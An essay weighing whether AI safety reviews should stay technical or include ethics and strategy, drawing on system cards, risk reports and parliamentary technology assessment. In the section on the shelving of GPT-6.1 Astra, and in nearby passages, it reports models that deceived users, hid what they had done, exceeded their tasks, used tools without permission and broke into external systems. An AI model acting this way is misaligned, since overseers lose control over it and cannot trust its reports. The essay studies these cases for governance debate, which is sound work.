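# Should AI safety reviews weigh ethics and strategy or stay narrowly technical?

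## What an AI safety review covers and what parliamentary technology assessment is

An AI safety review is a documented assessment of the risks of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The company that built the model usually writes the review, but outside evaluators and government institutes write others, some before release and some after. The people who write and read these reviews disagree about what they should cover. On a narrow view, reviewers should report what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold, and leave other questions to whoever decides on release. On a wider view, they should also ask whether the risk is fair to the people who would bear it, what competitors will do, and how the decision will affect the company's reputation.

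Legislatures faced this question decades before AI companies did. Since the 1970s, those in the United States and Europe have set up expert offices to advise them on technology. These offices have argued with their sponsors, and among themselves, about how far their advice should go beyond technical matters.

### Who reviews a model, and who reads the result

At the end of 2026, developers still do most of the testing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card for each model it releases. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Both documents are based on a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level of capability, called a threshold. The two most relevant frameworks here are Anthropic's *Responsible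 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

Outside evaluators add to this work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how much models can do on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a running list of the firm's work, has a July entry for the same model, covering tests for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal its users did not give it). OpenAI describes such evaluations as a supplement to its own. Government bodies also test models. OpenAI told a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that it had worked with bodies including the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, which now have different names and somewhat different mandates.

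Most readers of a review are inside the company. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk report and send it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. After approving it, these two pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose part of its board. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and the public gets a redacted version.

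### Four kinds of judgement

Suppose a company has built a model for chemists and named it Larch.

A technical finding is a statement, with evidence, about what a model can do, tends to do, or cannot do because of its safeguards. For example, Larch gave a workable route to 7 of 20 toxic test compounds with its safeguards off and to none with them on.

An ethical judgement concerns which harms matter, to whom they matter, and what a company may impose on people without their consent. An example is the judgement that even a tiny chance of a mass poisoning is too great a risk to impose on people who never agreed to Larch and will never use it.

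A strategic judgement concerns how competitors or states will respond. An example is that if the company holds Larch back, a rival with weaker safeguards will release something similar within three months. A reputational judgement concerns the deciding organisation's standing, for example that hospitals will stop buying from the company if a journalist traces a poisoning to Larch.

The sentences about the rival and the hospitals are forecasts that events could prove wrong, but they are not technical findings, because testing Larch could not settle them. They also involve different interests, since what a rival does may matter to everyone, while the loss of hospital customers matters mainly to the company.

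### One review from start to finish

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The review behind that release, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), shows where each kind of judgement enters.

An AI safety review starts with a choice of risks. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with inventing new ones, models in a position to sabotage important work, and the automation of research, above all AI research. The policy covers only catastrophic harms, on the scale of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and the company deals with lesser ones elsewhere. No test could show that pandemics belong on that list and mass unemployment does not. Before any testing began, somebody made an ethical judgement about which harms matter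 most.

Developers differ on which harms they list. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattack, and in August 2026 its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level, Critical. Anthropic tests cyber skills at length, but the table of thresholds in its policy leaves them out. Laws add further definitions. OpenAI wrote a separate document for the rules of California and the European Union, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's card also has a long chapter on the model's own welfare, which makes sense only if distress in a model might count as a harm.

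The next stage is testing, where the findings are almost entirely technical. For the weapons thresholds, Anthropic asked specialists in chemical and biological defence to act as attackers. They mostly used a version of the model without safeguards, since refusals would have hidden what it could do. They scored its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insight that only a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists rated the model equal to its predecessor and to a knowledgeable expert, while a third found it close to useless and gave it 0. In another exercise, teams that each paired biologists with people skilled in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant specialists from those of generalists. Anthropic also ran automated tests, including two long virology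 tasks on which the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the level worth noting.

Someone then has to judge what these mixed results show overall. Anthropic found it hard to tell whether the model passes the threshold for known weapons, and treated it as though it does. The company judged that the model falls short of the threshold for new weapons, because it rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic held that view "with some uncertainty" and still applied extra biological safeguards. These are technical conclusions, but how a reviewer responds to the uncertainty depends partly on whether overestimating or underestimating the model's abilities seems worse.

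The threshold for automated AI research leaves even more room for judgment. Anthropic counts it as met if models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double speed for reasons that plausibly trace back to automation. Double speed means that one year brings the progress two years would have brought at the old pace. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, effective scale grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two, so double speed is 81-fold growth in a single year, not 18-fold. The company need only observe or expect this, so a forecast can be enough to meet the threshold.

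In September 2026, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 placed the model below the company's early warning threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, in the card for its next model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated that the model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. On 10 November, in an amended prospectus for investors, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the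 company's research is heading. Still, someone who read only the card would have misunderstood where Anthropic thought it stood.

Next the reviewers judge the safeguards. Anthropic guards against biological misuse with classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones as they happen), access controls, rewards for outsiders who find a way past the defences, and security against theft of the model. With these in place, it rates the catastrophic risk from known weapons as low but not negligible. Part of the reviewers' job is to check that the safeguards are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* singles out an eleven-month gap in the safeguards as the most serious problem disclosed in the August risk report. But setting a classifier also means choosing between blocking legitimate users and letting attackers through.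 Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin in cybersecurity, knowing that it would block some harmless work. How many honest users to obstruct for each attacker stopped is both an ethical and a commercial question.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Most of the dispute depends on the difference between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. Suppose the reviewers of Larch conclude that its release would raise the yearly chance of a mass poisoning from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Better tests could correct that estimate, but they could not settle whether the extra 2 in 100,000 is tolerable, which is a question of risk acceptance. Two people may agree on the estimate but disagree about whether to accept the risk, because one is thinking of the patients whom new drugs would help and the other of the bystanders who would get nothing from Larch. They may also agree on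 what is tolerable but disagree about the estimate, and the two disagreements can look alike to an outsider.

Ratings in words make it harder to tell an estimate of risk from a judgment about whether the risk is acceptable. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it less sure of its models. The rating also rests on a chain of argument. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August consists largely of eight numbered claims, one of which is that the company's own threat modelling is sufficient. All of that is estimation, but somebody also chose where "low" begins, and a risk labelled "low" sounds already accepted.

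Companies separate, to some extent, the people who estimate risk from those who decide whether to accept it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and, as OpenAI describes it, advises on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". The company's leaders approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, but the report that experts draft for them must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. At both companies, then, the experts who estimate the risk also advise on whether to accept it, or at least draft the case for accepting it.

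Strategic judgement is also written into this step. A developer can argue from marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other models and tools already pose. If Anthropic uses that argument to help justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, its policy requires it to set out how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors. If the argument plays a major part, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. This role for strategy is recent. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026 the company has held that if it stopped alone, developers with the weakest protections might set the pace.

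The developer then decides on release, and the decision is seldom a plain yes or no. Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale with strict safeguards and kept Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser ones, for vetted users. Five months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview had described a model that the company chose not to release generally. Governments can also press a company to change its release plans. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to have access approved customer by customer. A company can also override the whole review process. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in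 the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

Reputational judgement has no official step in a safety review. It most likely enters at publication, when someone decides what outsiders may read. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. The stated reason was that METR had seen sensitive information. That is reasonable, but a communications team also protects the company's reputation. Strategic reasons can affect publication too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

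### Parliamentary technology assessment

Parliamentary technology assessment is analysis of a technology's consequences, done to inform a legislature. It grew out of a complaint that the US Congress depended on others for technical expertise. In the 1960s, members had to vote on supersonic airliners and missile defence, and most of the people who understood these technologies worked for the executive branch or for the firms that wanted the contracts. Emilio Daddario, a congressman from Connecticut, pressed for Congress to have its own expertise. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995.

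Congress wanted early warning of the likely effects of new technologies, good and bad, and from the start this included effects on the economy, the environment, the law and ordinary social life. An assessor with that brief who studies genetic testing begins with how often the tests are wrong, but soon has to consider what an insurer or an employer might do with a result, and what laws a parliament could pass about it. Many offices now set out the policy options and the probable consequences of each without recommending one, which suits politicians of every party.

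Western Europe took up the idea in the 1980s and adapted it. France created a parliamentary office in 1983 in which deputies and senators carry out the assessments themselves, with help from experts. The Netherlands and Denmark followed in the mid-1980s. The Danish Board of Technology became known for the consensus conference, at which a small panel of lay citizens questions experts for several days and then writes its own conclusions. The European Parliament began a programme in 1987, and the British Parliament opened an office in 1989. In 1990 the German Bundestag gave the work to a research institute in Karlsruhe, and several of these bodies formed a network.

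Parliamentary technology assessment bodies make a useful comparison because their staff have had to decide, in public and for five decades, how far to go beyond technical questions, as AI safety reviewers are doing now. They too are experts who write for decision-makers on subjects where the facts are uncertain and the sponsor may dislike the answer. Some stayed close to technical matters, while others, especially the Danes, treated the values of ordinary people as part of the evidence. Critics have accused these bodies of meddling in politics, and also of being too cautious to be useful.

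The likeness has limits. A parliamentary office usually studies a whole technology over a year or more and has no stake in selling it, whereas an AI company writes a system card about one of its own products, with a launch date ahead. When parliamentary assessors leave a value judgement to the client, such as whether to accept a risk, it goes to politicians whom voters can remove, while at Anthropic or OpenAI it goes to executives and a board.

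## The case for reviews confined to technical findings

People who want narrow reviews think that the people who test models are the wrong ones to rule on ethics and strategy, and that a test report is more useful when it contains only what the tests showed. Few of them think ethics and strategy are unimportant. Several prominent bodies in AI safety already work roughly this way.

### Bodies that stop at the findings

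The International AI Safety Report is a survey of research on general-purpose AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report sets out the evidence on what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to reduce those risks, but it makes no policy recommendations. A contributor may write that AI will probably displace many clerks, but not that governments should slow it down to protect their jobs. This rule hardly restricts the subjects contributors can cover. The first edition discussed bias, jobs, privacy and the environment as well as biological weapons and loss of control.

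The report would probably have lost some of its sponsors if it had also been meant to rank harms or advise on releases. Twenty-eight governments, including China's, agreed to produce it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. On the same day, a smaller group of governments without China reached a separate agreement with nine AI companies on testing models before release. Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative for the summit, spoke to MPs a week later in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He attributed China's absence from the testing agreement to the separate markets in which the companies operate, and to the "aligned values" and security ties that such intrusive testing needs. Those governments could still agree with China to review the evidence. Clifford said the report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate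 Change, which informs governments without telling them what to do. Governments would nominate the experts, mostly academics from outside government, so that every country could take part on equal terms.

Government institutes limit their role in a similar way. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the original British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. The British institute stated at its founding that it was not a regulator and that its tests would not certify any model as safe. These institutes also help write standards, which is more prescriptive work, but setting a standard for running a test is very different from ruling on a particular model.

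Outside evaluators often have a technical brief too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four that would work inside the company to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research; METR; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. METR's disagreement with Anthropic that month, over the threshold for automated research, was also about an estimate.

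### Competence and mandate

Testing a frontier model takes rare skills. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that private companies cannot adequately test for some national security risks, because they do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats. Government specialists do, which is a good reason to include them in reviews. But knowing how a nerve agent is made gives a specialist no special insight into whether bystanders should have to bear a small risk of exposure to one, so the specialist's opinion on that question deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

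Reviewers also have limited time. In 2024 the American institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million. A team of that size would have lost a week of testing for every week it spent debating fairness or the intentions of Chinese laboratories.

Testers also lack a mandate to decide what the public must put up with, even if they are trained in moral philosophy. Araujo and colleagues contrast the early institutes with the EU AI Office, which tests models but also regulates AI across the European market. The Office can make rulings because a law gave it that power, not because it is skilled at testing. Araujo and colleagues defend the narrow focus of institutes without such a law as a division of labour. AI will affect every sector, they argue, and the agencies that already oversee those sectors are better placed to deal with most of the effects, while advanced models change so fast that governments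 need one body dedicated to keeping up with them.

That defence depends on the other agencies doing their part. Critics of the early institutes complained that such a tight focus might neglect bias and fairness, or national competitiveness. If the body responsible for discrimination law never gets access to a model, no one examines the model for bias under this division of labour. Clifford himself told the MPs that he counted bias as a safety risk. But this complaint is about which subjects a review covers. An institute could measure how often a model treats two groups of job applicants differently, and publish the figures, without saying how much difference is tolerable.

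### Findings that others can check

In the Larch example, reviewers found that the imaginary model for chemists, with safeguards on, gave a workable route to none of 20 toxic compounds. A sceptic can check how much that finding shows. If the 20 compounds are a fair sample, a model that succeeds 14 per cent of the time would still fail on all 20 about one time in twenty, since 0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times is roughly 0.05. So the test cannot confidently rule out a success rate that high. If the reviewers tried 200 compounds and again found no workable route, the highest rate they could not confidently rule out would drop to about 1.5 per cent. The sceptic therefore knows what further testing to ask for and roughly how much work it would take. If the reviewers had written only that the remaining risk was acceptable, the sceptic could have disagreed but would have had nothing to check.

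Findings also allow comparisons between models, which verdicts tend to distort. Suppose a rival's model, like Larch, gives workable routes to 7 of the same 20 compounds with its safeguards off. The rival calls this acceptable and Larch's developer calls it unacceptable. Anyone who saw only the verdicts would conclude that the rival's model was safer, when the only difference is how much risk the two companies will tolerate.

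Comparison works only if testers examine the models under similar conditions. Clifford described a rule of thumb that testers need the model in whatever form the public will get it. They can test a chatbot as a chatbot, but they must be able to retrain a model if outsiders will be able to, and they need the full model if the developer will publish it in full. A finding that omits the test conditions is not much easier to compare than a verdict.

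The argument is strongest for findings that can be counted clearly, but real reviews also contain plenty of expert opinion. The chemists who tried Anthropic's model in September, for example, disagreed widely about it. Even then, a reader can see that their scores conflict and recruit more chemists.

### Who answers for the choice

When a risk falls on people who never agreed to it, they should be able to hold someone responsible. Voters can remove a minister, and courts and shareholders can at least challenge a board. The public can't easily hold a tester responsible, because hardly anyone outside the company will know who scored the chemistry results.

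Narrow reviews also keep executives from blaming the safety team. If Larch's reviewers declare the risk acceptable and someone later uses the model to poison a reservoir, the chief executive can point out that the safety team approved it. If the report gives only the figures, the chief executive has to take responsibility for the decision. The British institute's refusal to certify models has the same effect, because companies have no certificate to advertise.

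The main weakness of this argument is that, in an AI company, the person accountable for the decision also has the most to gain from approving it. Clifford recalled that OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, when it had no serious rival in chatbots. By late 2023 he expected heavy commercial pressure to release the next version early, since each month of testing kept the product from customers. Defenders of narrow reviews can accept all this and reply that if executives are too conflicted to accept risks on everyone's behalf, a regulator should decide instead. Giving the decision to the testers would not remove the conflict, because many of them work for the same executives.

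### Advice as a weakness

A report that sticks to test results gives its opponents less to attack, since they look for its weakest sentence. If Larch's reviewers add a prediction to their chemistry findings that a rival will release a similar model within three months, and none appears, critics will bring up the failed prediction every time someone cites the chemistry.

Recommendations also lead to bargaining. Suppose the reviewers recommend that the company hold Larch back, and the head of sales proposes releasing it to hospitals only, or in six weeks, or with one more filter. This is ordinary management, and one of those proposals may well be sensible. But the reviewers have staked their reputation on the recommendation, and they might weaken their findings to save it, changing "7 of 20 compounds" to "some compounds of concern". If they report only the count, nobody has a reason to compromise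 on it. Managers who reject a recommendation will also be tempted to dismiss the evidence with it, but if they receive only the evidence, they have to explain what is wrong with it in order to reject it.

Both arguments are plausible guesses about office politics, but there is little evidence for them from AI companies. The US Office of Technology Assessment adopted a policy of neutrality for similar reasons, and its history is a better test of them.

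### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results can stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that Jain also told the Wall Street Journal that the model tried to hide what it had or had not done and used outside tools and services without permission. The company's developer conference was the next day and would have been an obvious place to announce the model. The results outweighed the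 launch plan, and it was clear why they mattered without an ethical analysis of lying.

The model does not seem to have failed any of the capability thresholds in OpenAI's published framework, which concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had met the threshold for Critical, the top level of that framework, in cyberattack, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced its release on 3 September anyway, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Within the month, the next model was stopped for failing a standard for honesty and obedience, which the framework's scale does not cover. OpenAI was also changing its rules. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework after an unreleased model got into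 external systems during a cyber test. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* put alignment testing at the stage of internal use, before a model reaches customers, and the company acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

The bar that GPT-6.1 Astra failed was therefore an internal standard for model behavior, and Gangwar's account gives no score or pass mark for it. The measurements behind it were technical, since testers can count how often a model misreports its actions or oversteps its task. But how strict to make the standard was not a purely technical question. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain told journalists, as quoted in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026). The company had to decide where staying within a task becomes giving up lazily at the first obstacle.

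Testing cannot draw that line, as an invented example shows. Over 100 tasks, model A gives up needlessly 20 times and exceeds its permissions once, while model B gives up needlessly 5 times and exceeds its permissions 4 times. Choosing A means accepting 15 more needless failures to avoid 3 permission violations, or 5 failures per violation. Someone should prefer A only if they think a violation is more than five times as bad as a needless failure, and more testing would not settle how bad a violation is. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the choice was also commercial, because the improvement people expected most was in working without human help. OpenAI would have had to give up some of what it was selling to make the model ask permission more often.

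Reputation may also have been a factor. Kobie notes that OpenAI had recently admitted that its agents had broken into an Australian health statistics site and several American government sites, and leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. Another model that overstepped its instructions would have been especially embarrassing that month. It is unclear from Jain's explanation whether this made the company stricter.

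The case supports a modest version of the narrow view, in which evidence about a model's conduct is enough to stop a launch, but it does not show that a review confined to findings would have sufficed. OpenAI's head of safety systems was openly weighing usefulness against obedience, and the company's internal advisers both report results and recommend safeguards.

### The judgement nobody writes down

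The main objection to narrow reviews is that they leave out the judgement behind the decision. A reader with every test result for GPT-6.1 Astra would still not know how OpenAI had weighed trespasses against laziness, and a reader of Larch's report would not learn why the added risk of a mass poisoning was worth taking. If the decision turns out badly, investigators will be able to examine the chemistry but not the reasoning. Readers may also think that the test results alone determined the decision. Some philosophers go further and argue that the findings themselves contain value judgements.

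Defenders of narrow reviews can agree that somebody should write down the reasoning behind a decision, but they object to testers doing it. They think the person who accepts a risk should explain why and sign the explanation. Otherwise the public gets either the testers' guess at their employer's motives or a justification that subordinates wrote to fit a decision already made. The same objection could be made to Anthropic's procedure, in which experts draft the justification and the chief executive approves it.

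This is a persuasive answer to the question of who should write, but it does little good unless something obliges the decision-maker to write. OpenAI explained its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to the public largely through interviews and statements to journalists. A company could fully meet the narrow standard by publishing an impeccable test report and explaining its decision in a few remarks to the press, and outsiders would still not know how many trespasses the company would have allowed.

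## The case for including ethical judgements

People who want wider reviews think a review should include the reasoning behind a release decision. They also want reviewers to ask who could get hurt and whether a company may impose that risk on people who never agreed to it.

Some of these critics are professional risk assessors. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues argue that current methods test selectively, rely on undocumented assumptions about which risks to prioritise, and often make no serious attempt to trace how a system could harm society. Civil society groups make a similar complaint. For *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect people, spoke to dozens of specialists in AI evaluation and concluded that existing tests favour some kinds of risk over others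 and are especially bad at detecting effects on minorities. Two years later, the institute found that social effects were still hard to measure and that much oversight still depended on companies assessing themselves, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). Scholars of research ethics have gone furthest in practice by building their own review at Stanford.

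These critics object to reviews in which someone has ranked the harms without saying so, but they want different remedies. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to estimate, in broad bands, the likelihood and severity of a much wider set of harms, and to write down their assumptions. They leave others to decide which risks to accept. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to test products where people use them, and to have the legal power to block unsafe ones. Neither proposal requires testers to write a separate section on ethics.

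### Which harms get tested

Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic harms, and such a limit can exclude harms that kill more people on average. Releasing Larch, the imaginary model for chemists, adds 2 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a mass poisoning. If a mass poisoning would kill 10,000 people, that is 0.2 expected deaths a year. Suppose Larch also gives careless advice about mixing cleaning products, which kills two people a year. That is ten times as many expected deaths, yet a review limited to catastrophes would ignore them. A reviewer could reasonably defend that choice by arguing that societies recover from scattered accidents more easily than from massacres, or that consumer regulators will deal with the accidents, but no chemistry test supports either argument.

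No team has time to test everything, so somebody has to rank the harms, even if defenders of narrow reviews answer that testers should cover both. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that commercial incentives push large companies to test performance, and safety problems that could embarrass them, ahead of problems that may matter more to society. If they are right, a review without explicit ethics can end up with priorities that protect the company's reputation.

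That evidence comes from interviews in early 2024, and developers now test for more. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 covers child safety, mental health, bias and election integrity, though the company's catastrophic thresholds require none of these tests. In long test conversations, the model handled biological weapons better than its predecessor but handled surveillance and influence operations worse. Anthropic released it, which may well have been the right decision, but anyone who defends that decision has to say how much a setback on surveillance matters.

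Other harms are difficult to test for before release. *Risk of What* gives racial bias in access to healthcare and the erosion of democratic norms as examples of systemic harms, which build up gradually and indirectly. A laboratory cannot observe the erosion of democratic norms in a model that nobody has used yet. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues more generally that safety depends on the product built around a model and on how people behave when they use it, as well as on the model itself. A reviewer can still describe how such a harm might come about and who would suffer from it, but that description will be closer to an argument than to a measurement.

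### Who bears the risk

A low average risk can hide a high risk for a few people. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged as high-risk. A single figure for overall accuracy would not have shown this difference.

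The same thing could happen with Larch. Suppose hospitals use it to check prescriptions for 100,000 patients and it makes 1,000 errors, a rate of 1 per cent. If 5,000 of the patients belong to a minority whose genes affect how they process drugs, they might suffer 525 of those errors. Their error rate would be 10.5 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for everyone else, and a twentieth of the patients would bear more than half of the harm.

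A technical reviewer could discover this by reporting the errors for each group. But there are endless ways to divide patients into groups, and the reviewer has to decide which divisions matter. The reviewer also has to choose a definition of fairness, because the various definitions generally cannot all hold at once, as Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR*. Suppose a tool like COMPAS is applied to two groups of 100 defendants. In the first group 50 will reoffend, and in the second 20. In both groups the tool flags 80 per cent of future reoffenders and wrongly flags 20 per cent of everyone else, so its error rates are equal. In the first group it flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so a flag is right 80 per cent of the time. But in the second it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so a flag is right only half the time. Making a flag equally reliable in both groups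 would mean giving them different error rates. The reviewer therefore has to judge which kind of equality a court owes its defendants, and more data would not settle that.

### Wrongs that capability tests miss

Capability tests measure what a model can do, but some wrongs depend on what people agreed to. Two workers may face the same small chance of poisoning, one because she took a job at a chemical plant and the other because someone secretly stored chemicals next door. Most people would say that only the second was wronged.

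Research ethics has dealt with harm to bystanders for decades. In the Tuskegee study, American government doctors let syphilis go untreated in hundreds of Black men to watch the disease progress. The government later made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught it as a result. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, uses the case to argue that researchers also have duties to people who never enrolled in a study. Bystanders to a model release are in a similar position, since nobody asks for their consent.

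Deception is a harder example for advocates of ethical review, because testers can count it, but a count doesn't show how bad each lie is. If a model falsely tells a user that it has backed up her files, and the files happen to survive, the lie would add nothing to a tally of damage. Many people would still think the user had been wronged, and reviewers who score only damage have already taken a position against them.

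A product can also work exactly as intended and still cause harm. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of an unbiased facial recognition system that an authoritarian government could use to track down dissidents. Testing the system's accuracy would not reveal this risk.

Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI, including the British institute and AI companies' voluntary commitments, on six criteria from political theory. The arrangements were most consistently weak on public justification and on whether affected people can challenge the decisions that bind them. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, and he offers the pattern as a hypothesis. If he is right, an ethics chapter would supply only the justification, and people would still need somewhere to take a complaint.

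### Reviews that come too late

A system card describes a model that already exists. At that stage a company can add filters or restrict access, but it cannot easily change what the model learned. If a reviewer discovers that Larch was trained on medical records without their owners' consent, no filter will repair the wrong, and retraining could take months. With a launch date approaching, the reviewer will be under pressure to judge the problem acceptable.

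Bernstein and colleagues argue for ethical review at the start of a project, before researchers have settled on their data and methods. One researcher they interviewed received useful criticism of how the project collected data, but only after the data had been collected.

Early review also has a weakness, because reviewers know less at that stage. *Beyond Research Ethics* notes that ethics boards rely on what their members already know, and that some consequences of a study may be unknowable when the board meets. This is a serious problem for frontier models, because developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do. The sensible response is to review twice, looking at purpose and data before training and at abilities and safeguards before release. Only the second review looks much like today's system cards.

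### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The best-documented attempt at early ethical review began at Stanford in 2020, in response to a gap in American research rules. At universities and hospitals, Institutional Review Boards must approve research on human subjects. Under section 46.111 of the federal regulations, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* explains that people generally read this as an instruction to ignore risks to society.

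The rule is narrower than that reading suggests. SACHRP thinks it still allows boards to consider direct and immediate harm to outsiders. In a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders, for example, a board may ask whether the results would stigmatise the families, but not whether politicians might use them to justify putting such families under surveillance. SACHRP calls this test causal proximity, meaning that the more steps there are between the research and a harm, the less the board should consider it.

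That test would not suit AI safety reviews. Larch could be used to poison a reservoir only if someone chose to do it, obtained the ingredients and avoided the police. Under SACHRP's standard, that harm is probably too remote to consider, but it is the kind Anthropic's thresholds are meant to catch. AI reviewers already look further ahead than American ethics boards are allowed to. Most AI research never reaches those boards anyway, because it studies algorithms rather than people.

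Stanford made ethical review a condition of funding. Researchers who apply for a grant from the university's AI institute must write a short statement, usually a page or more, about the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They must also explain how the project's design will reduce those risks. After the institute picks the proposals it wants to fund, at least two professors read each statement, one from the project's own field and one from a different discipline. They can approve it or send it back with questions. The institute makes the final decision and releases no money until the process is over.

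One early proposal was for AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. It also noticed that a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those most at risk of dropping out, who are often poorer. A conventional test of how much the average student learned could have missed this. In response, the researchers promised to design the system for use with a teacher in the room, test it with diverse groups of students, and work with experts on fairness in education.

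In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent back all six of the large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones. On 26 of the small projects, panellists raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned. Applicants most often worried about whether their data represented everyone. Panellists most often pointed to harm to particular groups, which they raised on 11 projects, while applicants raised it on only seven.

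In a survey, 58 per cent of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The sample was small. Stanford University gives a margin of 37 to 77 per cent for the 58 per cent figure, which suggests about 26 respondents. In interviews covering 15 projects, only four researchers could name something specific they had changed, though one was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, acknowledge that they did not know what the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and that some had applied because they liked the idea of the review. The evaluation also did not measure whether the review reduced harm to society.

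Still, the results suggest that ethical review can be useful without being too burdensome. Busy scientists tolerated it, and outsiders regularly noticed things the project teams had missed. It is less certain that a frontier developer would tolerate it. Stanford's panel had influence because it could hold up a grant before the work began, and nobody outside an AI company has similar power over a training run.

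### The welfare of models

A second precedent is that Anthropic's system cards include assessments of the model's welfare, meaning whether it might have experiences or interests that matter for their own sake.

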